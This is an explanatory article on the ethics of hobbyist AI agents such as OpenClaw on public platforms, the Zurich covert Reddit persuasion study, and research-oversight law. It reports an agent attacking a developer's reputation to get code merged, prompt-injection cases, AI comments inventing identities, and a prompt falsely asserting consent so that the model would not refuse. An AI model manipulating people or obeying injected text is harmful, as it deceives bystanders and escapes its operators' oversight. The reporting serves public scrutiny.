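# Ethics and oversight of hobbyist AI agent experiments on live public platforms

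## AI agents run by individuals on public platforms

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools and accounts that let it take many actions in a row without a human approving each one. Its operator is the person who sets it up, gives it a goal and accounts, and can switch it off. Companies and universities run agents, and since late 2025 private individuals have too, often on a spare computer at home, to handle their email or just to see what happens. Some of these agents act in public, posting on forums, editing Wikipedia, sending code to software projects and writing to strangers. A hobbyist is an operator who runs such an agent independently, outside any institution that reviews the activity.

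Such agents appear on platforms, which are shared online services like Reddit, GitHub or Wikipedia. Platforms contain communities with their own rules and moderators, such as a subreddit or an open-source project. Most people there never agreed to deal with software, and those who have to deal with an agent anyway are bystanders. Bystanders often lose only a few minutes, but the harm can be much greater. The agent MJ Rathbun, for example, publicly attacked a developer's reputation to get its code accepted. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called this "significantly worse" than earlier agent spam.

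### OpenClaw

The best-known software for running such an agent is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started as a weekend project in November 2025. It runs on the user's own machine and connects a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI to that machine's files and programs, and to chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. In the project's first months, Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, objected to the name "Clawdbot" on trademark grounds, so Steinberger changed it to Moltbot and a few days later to OpenClaw.

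OpenClaw grew very fast. At the turn of January and February 2026, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard reported in Scientific American's *OpenClaw* that the project had more than 116,000 stars (users' public bookmarks) on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Within days, Binns (2026) reported more than 140,000 in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*. By 26 August 2026 the project had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (copies that other people make to change the code), according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, which ranks it as the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Stars and forks measure interest, but they are weak evidence of how many agents are running on a given day. Osawa and Drew, in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, described volunteers trying to keep up with demand. An OpenClaw Foundation now employs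 some of the maintainers, and new versions still come out regularly, including OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* in October.

A hobbyist needs very little to start running an agent. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists five requirements: a free program, a key to Anthropic's paid model service, WhatsApp on a phone, a machine that stays on, and some comfort with typing commands. Béchard named the new agent Cy, chose "sharp and efficient" as its manner and Claude as its model, and soon had it transcribing voice memos.

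### What makes up an agent

A language model retains nothing between sessions. Everything that makes Cy a particular agent is stored in plain text files on the operator's computer, and the software gives them to the model each time. The personality file, SOUL.md, holds "persona, boundaries, tone," according to OpenClaw's documentation. The agent reads it at the start of every session, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by the research group Bau Lab. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions. Dated daily notes and a longer file, MEMORY.md, serve as memory.

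The agent can rewrite many of its own instructions. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default set of instructions as of November 2026, tells the agent to write things down because "mental notes do not survive a restart", and to update AGENTS.md when it learns a lesson. So an operator who wrote careful instructions in March may have an agent working from somewhat different ones in June, even without editing them.

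An agent can use tools to run commands, read and write files, and browse the web. It can also use "skills", which are small packages of instructions and scripts for a particular job. To act on a platform, it needs an account there. Some operators let an agent use their own account, while others give it a separate name and email address, in which case the account's page may not link it to a person.

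These agents differ from chatbots because they wake up on a schedule, which lets them act when nobody has written to them. OpenClaw's developers long called this scheduled wake-up a heartbeat.

### From a wake-up to a public post

An agent told to take part in an online forum can keep acting while its operator is at work. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documents the design that hobbyists were using in early 2026. A timer wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic log-ins), day and night, unless the operator has set active hours. The software then tells the model to read a checklist, follow it strictly, and send back a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. Newer versions replace the checklist file with an ordinary scheduled job. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a "Proactive check" that also runs every 30 minutes and that the operator can edit,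 disable or delete. The operator has complete control at this stage but has to use it in advance.

The software then combines the instruction with the personality file and recent notes and sends them to the model provider, the company whose computers run the model. The provider can refuse the request or close the operator's account. Otherwise the model responds, perhaps by requesting a tool to fetch the forum's newest posts. The software fetches them and sends the text back to the model, so the agent's instructions now include text written by strangers. Models cannot reliably distinguish text they should only read from instructions they should follow, and people exploit this weakness with a technique security researchers call prompt injection. Binns describes a researcher who emailed an OpenClaw agent a message containing a hidden instruction, which the agent carried out immediately.

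Once the model drafts a post, whether a human can review it before publication depends mostly on a rule in the AGENTS.md template. The agent may freely do "anything the user asked for", including posting, but must ask before "public or outbound actions the user did not request". This operator asked the agent to participate in a forum, which on a natural reading covers every later post, so the agent would not ask again. The rule is also only a sentence in a text file, so it works only as far as the model follows it, and the operator can delete it. An operator who wants firmer control can withhold the account's credentials or limit the agent's tools, though this makes the agent less convenient to use. According to GitHub's interview with the maintainers, users complained about tighter restrictions, and Steinberger calls the balance between convenience and a safe default "a hard game".

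When an AI agent submits a post, the platform can reject it, limit how often the account posts, or demand proof of who runs the account. A moderator can hold the post for approval, but on most forums moderators remove posts after publication, when people have already read them.

The operator, still at work, may hear nothing, because under the early 2026 defaults a wake-up sent the operator no message. The chat history also hid the wake-up prompts, though the underlying transcript could still contain them. The operator can find out what the agent did by looking, but may otherwise learn of it from a complaint. Meanwhile, the agent may have added a note to its memory that will shape what it does at the next wake-up.

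### Who can see and stop what

Six parties have a hand in that post, and what each can see does not line up well with what each can do.

| Party | Can see | Can control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The files, the transcript and the agent's accounts, on looking | The goal, personality, schedule, tools and off switch |
| Model provider | The text going into and out of its model | Access to the model, and what the model refuses to do |
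| Maker of the agent software | Little of what any one copy does | The default instructions and settings, which users can change |
| Platform | The account, its posts and their timing | Sign-up rules, rate limits, suspension |
| Community moderators | The posts and the account's public history | Local rules, removal, bans within the community |
| Bystander | A name and some text | Whether to answer, ignore or report |

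The provider's row does not apply when an operator runs a freely downloadable model at home, which OpenClaw allows. The bystander has the least information, and cannot tell from the text whether an operator is supervising the agent closely, has forgotten about it, or is typing the words by hand.

### Moltbook, a site for agents

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook in late January 2026 as a forum for agents to use and humans to watch. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities called submolts. The site supplies agents with a skill file that sets a minimum of four hours between visits and suggests topics, such as something the agent helped "your human" with that day. Agents there debated their own consciousness and founded a lobster-themed religion, Crustafarianism, and screenshots circulated worldwide.

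*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers nearly 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 active agents. It also shows that the number of new active agents eventually fell to a few tens a day. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and took on Schlicht and the co-founder Ben Parr, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026).

Most of the problems that agents cause for bystanders do not arise on a site like Moltbook. Its readers expect posts from software, so an agent that posts there fools few people and takes up little of any volunteer's time. But a badly configured database exposed 35,000 email addresses, according to *Agentic AI in the Wild*, an Alan Turing Institute analysis reprinted by LLRX. People who saw the screenshots elsewhere also had no way to judge what they were looking at.

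Humans were unexpected participants on Moltbook, a site for AI agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million registered agents, roughly 88 agents per person. For a time, anyone could post as any agent. The site later added checks meant to keep humans out, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) documents how people bypassed them to run spam and prompt-injection campaigns.

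The common estimate that about half of the activity on Moltbook was human most likely comes from *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Li looked only at timing. An agent on a regular wake-up schedule should post at regular intervals, whereas a person prompting it by hand will make the intervals less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours, which have the same mean, give about 1.06. Li classified the 15.3% of accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1.0 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% fell in between.

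The "half" is a share of accounts, not of activity. It covers only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, which leaves out 82% of all authors, and "human-influenced" does not mean that a human wrote the posts. The method can also exclude autonomous agents from the autonomous group, because Li describes an agent as deciding at each wake-up whether to post. An agent that posts at random on half of its wake-ups, without human involvement, scores about 0.7 and is excluded. Running on a computer that sleeps at night can push the score higher.

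Li had no accounts whose true status was known, and relied instead on a shutdown after which every agent needed new credentials. Li's two interpretations of that event are inconsistent. One passage has the human-influenced accounts coming back first because someone had to log them in again, while another has the scheduled agents resuming before their operators did because they needed no such help. The 54.8% is best taken as a rough indication that hands-on prompting was common.

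Other studies reach different conclusions. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates that 15 to 20% of active posters were under some human steering, based on posting patterns and profile disclosures. The researchers had first removed a large amount of automated spam from the data. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot tell whether a given agent is autonomous, because the site does not verify it.

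Part of the disagreement is over what counts as human involvement. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Cobus Greyling, who works at an agent company, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction", since people create the accounts and write the prompts. This is right about where the agents came from, but it goes too far if it means that someone approves each post. One person can also be responsible for a great deal of activity. Li found that four accounts, probably under a single controller, had produced 32% of the comments collected up to that point and had posted nearly all of theirs on one day.

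### Experiments on strangers

Many hobbyists call what they do an experiment. Researchers have an established practice of running field experiments, in which they change something in people's ordinary surroundings and measure how they respond. For example, a political scientist might mail voters two versions of a reminder and then compare turnout. The recipients usually don't know they are in a study, and might behave differently if they did. An operator who writes a personality for an agent, releases it among strangers and watches how they react is doing something that looks similar, even if no one records any measurements.

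At a university, the political scientist would first have to submit a plan to an ethics committee, which reviews research on people before it starts. In the United States this committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB. The plan sets out who will be affected, what will happen to them, what could go wrong and what they will be told. The committee weighs the risks against what the study might teach, and can approve it, ask for changes or turn it down. The people affected may still find an approved study unacceptable. The University of Zurich team that covertly tested AI-written arguments on Reddit users was widely condemned, even though its study had been through ethics review.

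A hobbyist with a spare computer and a model provider's API key can put an agent in front of the same Reddit users without any committee reviewing the plan, whereas a university must seek approval before it experiments on strangers. This leaves the question of what a private person must do.

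## The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, a group of researchers posted comments written by language models on r/ChangeMyView, a debating community on Reddit, without telling anyone there. Unlike a hobbyist, they had first submitted their plan to an ethics committee at the University of Zurich. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) takes its title from the assessment of Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who has studied online communities for over twenty years.

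r/ChangeMyView has almost 4 million users. Someone posts an opinion they hold but might give up, and others try to talk them out of it. A poster who finds that a reply has shifted their view awards it a "delta", written ∆. Anyone replying directly to the post must challenge at least part of it, and the moderators insist on civility. They also forbid bots and undisclosed AI-generated text. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, had left most other social media because of its hostility. MacGregor told the Washington Post's Ho, in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, that the subreddit had been "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas".

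### How the experiment worked

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, a short unsigned paper they wrote while the experiment was still running. Earlier studies had found language models persuasive, but many used paid participants who knew they were being observed. The Zurich group wanted to see whether the effect held among people arguing for their own reasons.

For each new post, a model checked whether a reply would need knowledge from after 2023, which the writing models might lack. If so, the researchers skipped the post. They randomly assigned the rest to three conditions, balancing the groups by topic and readability. In the generic condition, the writing models received only the post's title and text. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation,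 based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. For the community-aligned condition, the researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten rules.

The models produced sixteen drafts for each post, and another model judged the drafts in pairs, in a knockout tournament, to pick one. A member of the team read each comment to check that it was not harmful or unethical. An account then posted the comment after a random delay centred on 15 minutes and never shorter than 10, presumably because an instant reply would have looked suspicious. Since a person approved every comment, these accounts had closer supervision than a typical hobbyist's AI agent.

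Reports of the experiment's size differ. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), a study of what the accounts wrote, counts 1,532 in the archive that the moderators later released with Reddit's permission. The missing 251 had probably disappeared from the site before anyone compiled the archive. The researchers' paper covers only 1,061 posts, most likely because they wrote it before the experiment ended.

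The researchers said that they started 34 accounts and that 21 of these received shadow bans within two weeks, which let them read the subreddit but hid their posts from everyone else. The other 13 remained active. Jaidka and Ahmed found 33 account names in the archive, so one of the original 34 probably left no surviving comment. According to the researchers, the 13 accounts posted 10 to 15 times a day, compared with about 7,000 posts a day on the whole subreddit. The 10 to 15 must be the combined total, because that many posts a day from each account would have produced well over 15,000 comments in four months.

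### Results and their weaknesses

The researchers reported the share of comments that earned a delta, with 95% confidence intervals to show how much each figure could have varied by chance.

| Condition | What the writing model received | Share earning a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and the poster's guessed traits | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Generic | The post only | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
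| Community-aligned | The post, with a model trained on winning comments | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Human baseline | | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

On these figures, the models were three to six times as persuasive as people. The table does not support The Decoder's claim that the personalised comments were the most persuasive. The intervals fit groups of about 160 posts each, so the gap between personalised and generic comments is roughly two deltas. Profiling strangers, the most intrusive part of the design, made no measurable difference.

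The bigger problem is that the researchers excluded every post that had since disappeared, which cut the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. A poster who loses interest or dislikes the replies may delete the post without awarding a delta, so excluding such posts makes the models look better than they were. The researchers did not say whether they applied the same exclusion to the human comments.

The three conditions together earned about 70 deltas. In the worst case, where none of the deleted posts earned one, the rate across all 1,061 posts is 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate of 2.7%. The Decoder's totals, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, give 7.7%. So the models probably did earn deltas at a higher rate than the average human comment, though perhaps by a factor of two or three.

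The average human comment is also a weak benchmark, because the average includes hasty replies, whereas each AI comment had been chosen over fifteen others. The researchers therefore also compared their models with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The "experts" in that group had also collected at least 30 deltas, and the personalised comments did better than 98% of them. This ranking depends heavily on the missing posts. The community-aligned comments, at 9%, beat only about 75% of the experts, and a true rate of 7 or 8% would put the models a little below that. They would still be persuasive, but a fair number of regular human users would be more so.

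The researchers also could not know who was human. As The Atlantic pointed out, the comparison assumes that nobody else on the subreddit was using AI to write arguments, and some of the posters who awarded deltas may have been bots too. The experiment could not show whether the comments persuaded people through good arguments or convincing lies, because many of them relied on experiences that the models had made up.

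Later experiments suggest that the direction of the result was right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people who had given informed consent talked with either a human persuader or a model, without being told which. But deltas come from people who concede a point in threads they started in order to be challenged, and influencing people who have not asked for an argument is much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave some participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, compared with 0.36 for other participants after a single openly persuasive conversation.

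### Invented lives

The accounts posted invented personal histories. In a thread about sexual violence against men, one described being abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. Another attacked the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported all three. The Decoder found an account that claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, and others that posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans. The moderators also listed an account that posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse.

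All of this passed human review. The researchers maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder describes one account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. Either the reviewer missed that comment or the team defined harm narrowly.

Jaidka and Ahmed tried to measure how common such tactics were by having a language model, Llama 3.3, label each of the 1,532 archived comments. The model labeled 67.2% as either referring to a social identity or claiming one. That figure includes "identity targeting", which can be as little as a passing mention of teenagers or Abrahamic faiths. A better measure of invented identities is "identity adoption", where the account claims an identity in the first person, which appeared in 657 comments (42.9%). Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels themselves and found no systematic errors,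 though the sample was small.

By the same method, 64.7% of the comments appealed to personal experience, which no language model has had, while only 3.9% cited formal credentials. Jaidka and Ahmed also found disagreement in 93.3% of the comments. They regard this as a mark of the covert accounts, since earlier studies found agreement and disagreement about equally common in human comments on the forum. This comparison is weaker, because the subreddit's rules require a direct reply to disagree with something. The archive doesn't show which condition produced which comment, so nobody outside the team can test The Decoder's suspicion that personalisation encouraged the false identities.

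The researchers also gave their profiling model false information about consent. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published the model's instructions, which stated that the Reddit users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and that it should therefore not worry about ethics or privacy. No user had given such consent. The statement was probably meant to stop the model from refusing, since commercial models sometimes decline to profile private individuals. The researchers said that they had used only broad demographic traits and a two-step process that protected privacy. According to The Decoder, this fits poorly with their preregistered plan, which instructed the model to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive.

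### What the ethics committee reviewed

The Ethics Committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the project in April 2024, seven months before the first comment was posted. The project was on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, and only one of its four studies involved chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university later repeated this advice to reporters.

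The researchers then told nobody about the experiment until they had their data, and they broke the subreddit's rule on AI. The ethics committee could not have stopped them. Under its rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich*, it examines projects when their leaders ask and gives opinions, which the university describes as recommendations without legal force. The researchers wrote in their paper that the committee had "approved" the study. Readers used to American institutional review boards, which can forbid a study, would take that to mean more than it did in Zurich.

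The researchers also changed their plan after the review. According to the moderators, the committee had looked at "values based arguments", and the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without going back to it. The switch may have been within the rules. The researchers had pointed the moderators to a provision for group applications, which let a team register several studies before settling the details of each. The committee's current guide for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), still contains such a provision. A group application can run for up to four years, and a change of plan needs a new application only if the researchers themselves judge that it turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes".

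If the same test applied in 2024, a team placing covert chatbots among strangers would already have had to answer "yes" to the questions about deception and about people who take part without knowing it, and switching to profiling would not have changed those answers. The faculty's current form, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), has no question about inferring people's traits from their public posts. A team could therefore have added profiling, the most intrusive part of the study, in good faith and without triggering a second review.

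Even a careful committee might have missed some of what followed. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst said that she would have required the moderators' authorisation and a debriefing, but doubted that she could have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist. A committee can read a questionnaire before it goes out, but in April 2024 the comments did not exist, because the models would write each one in response to a future post.

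It is also unclear whose study it was by the time it began. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, with no Zurich staff or students involved. It therefore held the researchers responsible. Yet the university had earlier formally warned the study's leader, and the researchers had presented themselves to the moderators as a Zurich team with a Zurich approval number. If the university's later account is right, its review covered people who no longer worked there when they posted the first comment.

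### Notice, complaint and reply

On 17 March 2025, after data collection ended, the researchers wrote to the moderators and asked to debrief the subreddit. They described the message as a disclosure step in their approved study. The moderators objected strongly, which seems to have surprised the researchers, and asked for an apology and a promise not to publish. The Atlantic reports that the researchers refused both, and the two sides argued for more than a month.

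The researchers argued that the setting was ethical because people on r/ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their own views. They said that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible, since "an unaware setting was necessary" to learn how people respond to manipulators who don't announce themselves. In their view, experiments with consenting, paid participants could not show this. They also said that they had checked every comment and that their accounts made up a negligible part of the traffic. They apologised for breaking the community's rule but considered the research question important enough to justify doing so. In their paper, they also presented the results as a reason for platforms to get better at detecting such accounts.

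The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university. They asked it to advise against publication and do what it could to prevent it, investigate how the study had passed review, and apologise publicly. They also asked it to supervise AI experiments on people more strictly and require researchers to get moderators' explicit permission before interacting with users. They thought group applications invited abuse. They also disputed the study's value, noting that OpenAI had recently tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView discussions, without experimenting on the forum's live users.

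The moderators were open to research. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator pointed to a list of studies the subreddit had taken part in and said the team was happy to supply researchers with data. But the team would not accept a study that manipulated members without asking first. The moderators made clear that they would have refused this one, though whether they are entitled to refuse on a community's behalf is a separate question.

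The chair of the ethics committee replied that, after a careful investigation, the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The chair said the committee would review such studies more strictly in future and coordinate with communities beforehand. However, the university sided with the researchers on publication. It said that it had no legal power to prevent it, and that suppressing the paper would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks, including trauma, were "minimal".

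In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), posted on 26 April, the moderators told users everything about the experiment except the researchers' names. They listed the 13 accounts still active and left the comments up for a while so users could see what had happened in their own threads. Anyone who had awarded one of these accounts a delta in November learned only then that AI had written the comment. The university's current guide requires researchers who have deceived people to tell them immediately after data collection ends, and to get their written consent afterwards to use anything collected covertly.

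### Reddit steps in

The university's position lasted about three days. On Monday 28 April Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, wrote in the thread that the experiment was "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and broke Reddit's user agreement. He announced a ban on all the accounts and "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. The next day, Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the researchers would not publish, which the university described as the researchers' own decision. The researchers apologised in full to the community and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data.

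A month of private complaint had failed to bring about the change of mind, which came just after publicity and the threat of legal action. One researcher wrote to a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats and asked for secrecy to protect their family. The researchers, who had profiled strangers from their posting histories, stayed anonymous because the university would not name them or their department.

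Reddit handled the experiment less well than Lee's post suggests. A spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them, which fits with the 21 shadow bans. Reddit's systems caught those accounts early but missed the 13 that went on posting for months. The researchers reported that no user had raised a suspicion that AI was writing the comments, and took this as a sign that such accounts could blend in unnoticed. The accounts may well have fooled users, but they were much less successful at evading Reddit's automated checks.

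The outcome of the legal demands is unclear. Lee did not explain what they were, and Swissinfo later reported that the university still had to deal with them. In their June 2026 account, Jaidka and Ahmed mention the bans, the warning and the withdrawal of the paper, but no lawsuit or settlement. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo that reports of profiling pointed to possible breaches of the law. Her office had not opened a formal investigation. It first had to establish whether the university or private individuals had run the study.

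The university promised stricter review, and its current checklist covers the moderators' complaint. Question 10 concerns whether the research might conflict with the norms of a platform to which participants belong. According to the explanatory note, researchers often need to work with the community's representatives. The form has no record of changes, so the question may predate the affair. The checklist also gives moderators much less than they asked for. Researchers do not always have to follow local rules, according to the note, but they must carefully weigh and justify any departure. Answering "yes" to the question leads only to a recommendation that they apply to the committee.

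## When running an agent counts as research on people

The Zurich researchers accepted from the start that they were doing research on people. Few hobbyists would describe themselves that way, but if they are doing such research, it brings formal duties of ethics review and informed consent (agreement that people give freely, knowing what will happen and what the risks are).

### The American definition

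The main American rules on research with people are federal regulations known as the Common Rule. They are based on the Belmont Report, in which a national commission set out three principles in the late 1970s: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Section 46.102 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Generalizable knowledge roughly means findings that should hold beyond the case studied.

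A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information by interacting with them or intervening in their surroundings, and then uses or analyses that information. A person also counts as a human subject if the investigator obtains private information that identifies them.

If a hobbyist has an agent give advice on a gardening forum for a month to see how people respond, the people who reply look a lot like human subjects. The agent communicates with them, and the operator reads what they write. The agent's replies probably count as intervention under the Common Rule, which includes manipulating someone's environment for research purposes. This could hold even if they don't count as interaction, which the rule defines as contact "between investigator and subject", because a program wrote them. Being an amateur doesn't obviously exempt the operator either. The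 rule's phrase "whether professional or student" was most likely meant to include students, not to exclude amateurs.

This hobbyist falls outside the definition because the project isn't research. The operator has no plan for what to record and nothing to compare, so the project is hardly systematic. Research must also be designed to produce general knowledge, and the operator mostly wants to know what this agent will do on this forum. Blogging about the project afterwards doesn't change that, because under federal guidance publication alone does not turn an activity into research, as the bioethicist Michelle Meyer notes in a chapter of Selinger, Polonetsky and Tene's *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (2018). The rule also excludes journalism that focuses on the specific individuals it collects information about, which might cover a post about how one moderator dealt with the agent.

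Suppose a hobbyist switches the agent between a friendly and a blunt manner every week, counts the thank-yous, and writes a guide telling other operators which works better. The comparison is systematic and its results are meant to apply elsewhere, so it fits the federal definition of research on human subjects. The hobbyist still doesn't need anyone's approval, because the Common Rule applies only to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates.

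University researchers without federal money usually still need approval because, unlike hobbyists, they have employers who require it. According to Meyer's chapter, 74 to 90% of institutions with a federal research agreement had voluntarily extended it to all their human-subjects research, and virtually every academic institution has its own policy requiring review.

Some research that fits the definition is exempt from most of the requirements. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19 vaccination* reports one such experiment, which used adverts on Meta's platforms. The University of Texas at Austin's IRB ruled it exempt, and the researchers did not seek consent, because they saw only aggregate figures, not individuals' data. An agent's operator rarely sees only aggregate figures, because the transcript on their computer contains each person's username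 next to what they wrote.

### Maryland's wider rule

Maryland has removed the funding condition. After Ellen Roche died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001, state lawmakers extended the federal safeguards to all research in the state, according to Relias Media's *Are you up on your state's research requirements?* Under section 13-2002 of the Maryland Code (2026), anyone conducting research using a human subject must follow the federal regulations, even where those regulations would not otherwise apply.

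The statute, in section 13-2001 of the Maryland Code (2013), takes its definitions from the federal rules. So in Baltimore the hobbyist who only watches the gardening forum still doesn't need an IRB's approval, but the one who compares two manners and writes the guide probably does. The federal exemptions still apply, as the Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained when the bill passed, but the closest one, for "benign behavioral interventions", requires the subject to agree beforehand. The Attorney General also quoted federal advice that investigators should not decide for themselves that their work is exempt. A person working alone has nobody else to decide. They could pay an outside IRB, as the genetic testing company 23andMe does for most of its research, but few hobbyists seem likely to do so.

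The Maryland Attorney General describes the law as covering research "conducted in Maryland". That clearly includes an operator in Baltimore, but it is much less clear whether it includes an operator in Oregon whose agent replies to somebody in Baltimore.

In 2014 two University of Maryland law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, tried to use the statute against Facebook and the dating site OkCupid. Facebook had altered the news feeds of about 689,000 people to test the effect on their moods, and OkCupid had lied to users about how compatible they were. MediaPost reported that the professors wrote to the state's attorney general, Douglas Gansler, urging him to seek a court order against further experiments without informed consent. Grimmelmann had also asked both companies for the minutes of their review boards, which Maryland law makes public. According to CBS News' *Md.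 To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*, Facebook refused and OkCupid never answered. Grimmelmann took this as an admission that they had no such boards.

Facebook replied that the federal and Maryland requirements "do not apply to research conducted under these circumstances". Calling the study "research" did not help its case, and one of its lawyers had already done so several times in a letter to Grimmelmann. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board Approval Is Illegal* mocked him for treating the word as a "gotcha", and objected that on his reading basically every company that studies people in Maryland would be breaking the law. Gansler promised to review the complaint. No court seems to have ruled on it, so the statute's reach online remains untested.

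The companies had a better argument, based on the definition of research itself. Businesses constantly measure how people use their products in order to improve them, and the federal rules do not count this as research unless it also aims to produce general knowledge. According to Meyer's chapter, Facebook's experiment would easily have passed as quality improvement if the company had written it up a little differently or not published it, even though users would have seen the same altered feeds. A hobbyist can avoid the Maryland rule even more easily, by not writing the guide.

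The state has modest powers even against someone who clearly breaks the statute. Section 13-2004 of the Maryland Code lets the attorney general seek an injunction or other relief to prevent unlawful research, but not if a federal agency has decided that an investigation is unwarranted. An agent that runs for a weekend will have finished long before a case reaches court.

### What Swiss law covers

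In Switzerland, whether research needs ethics approval depends more on its subject than on who pays for it. The Human Research Act, in force since 2014, covers research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. Anyone doing such research needs authorisation from a cantonal ethics committee. Political persuasion on Reddit falls outside the act, so the Zurich study went to the faculty's advisory committee instead.

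A Swiss hobbyist could need authorisation to test an agent's insomnia advice on strangers and record how they slept, if the aim was to produce general knowledge. But the hobbyist could have the agent covertly argue with the same strangers about immigration without needing authorisation. Swiss data protection law might still apply, since it covers private individuals unless they use the data only for personal purposes. It would be much more relevant to profiling people from their posts than to deceiving them in conversation.

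### Two studies with no "human subjects"

Committees have also decided that studies with real people at the other end of an email involved no human subjects.

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get security holes into Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most web servers, by disguising them as small repairs. They emailed patches, or proposed code changes, under invented names to the maintainers who decide what goes into Linux. Each patch was supposed to fix a real but minor bug while creating the conditions for a serious one. If a maintainer approved it, the researchers planned to point out the flaw and send a correct version so that no bad code would be merged. They kept the patches to a few lines to avoid wasting the maintainers' time.

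Wu and Lu did not think that this was research on people and did not ask their IRB beforehand. They went to the IRB after other researchers objected to the project in late 2020, and it agreed that the project was not research on people. Wu and Lu reasoned that they had studied the patching process rather than individual behaviour and had collected no personal information.

The words "about whom" in the federal definition give this some support. A researcher who phones a shop to ask its opening hours learns about the shop, so it would make little sense to call the person who answers a human subject. But to find out whether a maintainer would be fooled, the Minnesota researchers deceived a particular person and watched what that person decided. The "process" is hard to separate from the behaviour of the people carrying it out.

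In April 2021 another member of the research group sent the maintainers some poor patches. The group said the patches came from a new bug-finding tool, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another round of the experiment. He wrote that "our community does not appreciate being experimented on" and banned contributions from the whole university. Developers then reviewed more than 400 earlier Minnesota contributions and found that most were fine. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board later found that developers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches in the original experiment.

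The bad code did no damage, and reading a few short patches cannot have taken long. Checking afterwards took far more work, because the maintainers no longer knew which Minnesota patches they could trust. An estimate of the time needed to review five lines of code would have missed nearly all of the work the patches caused.

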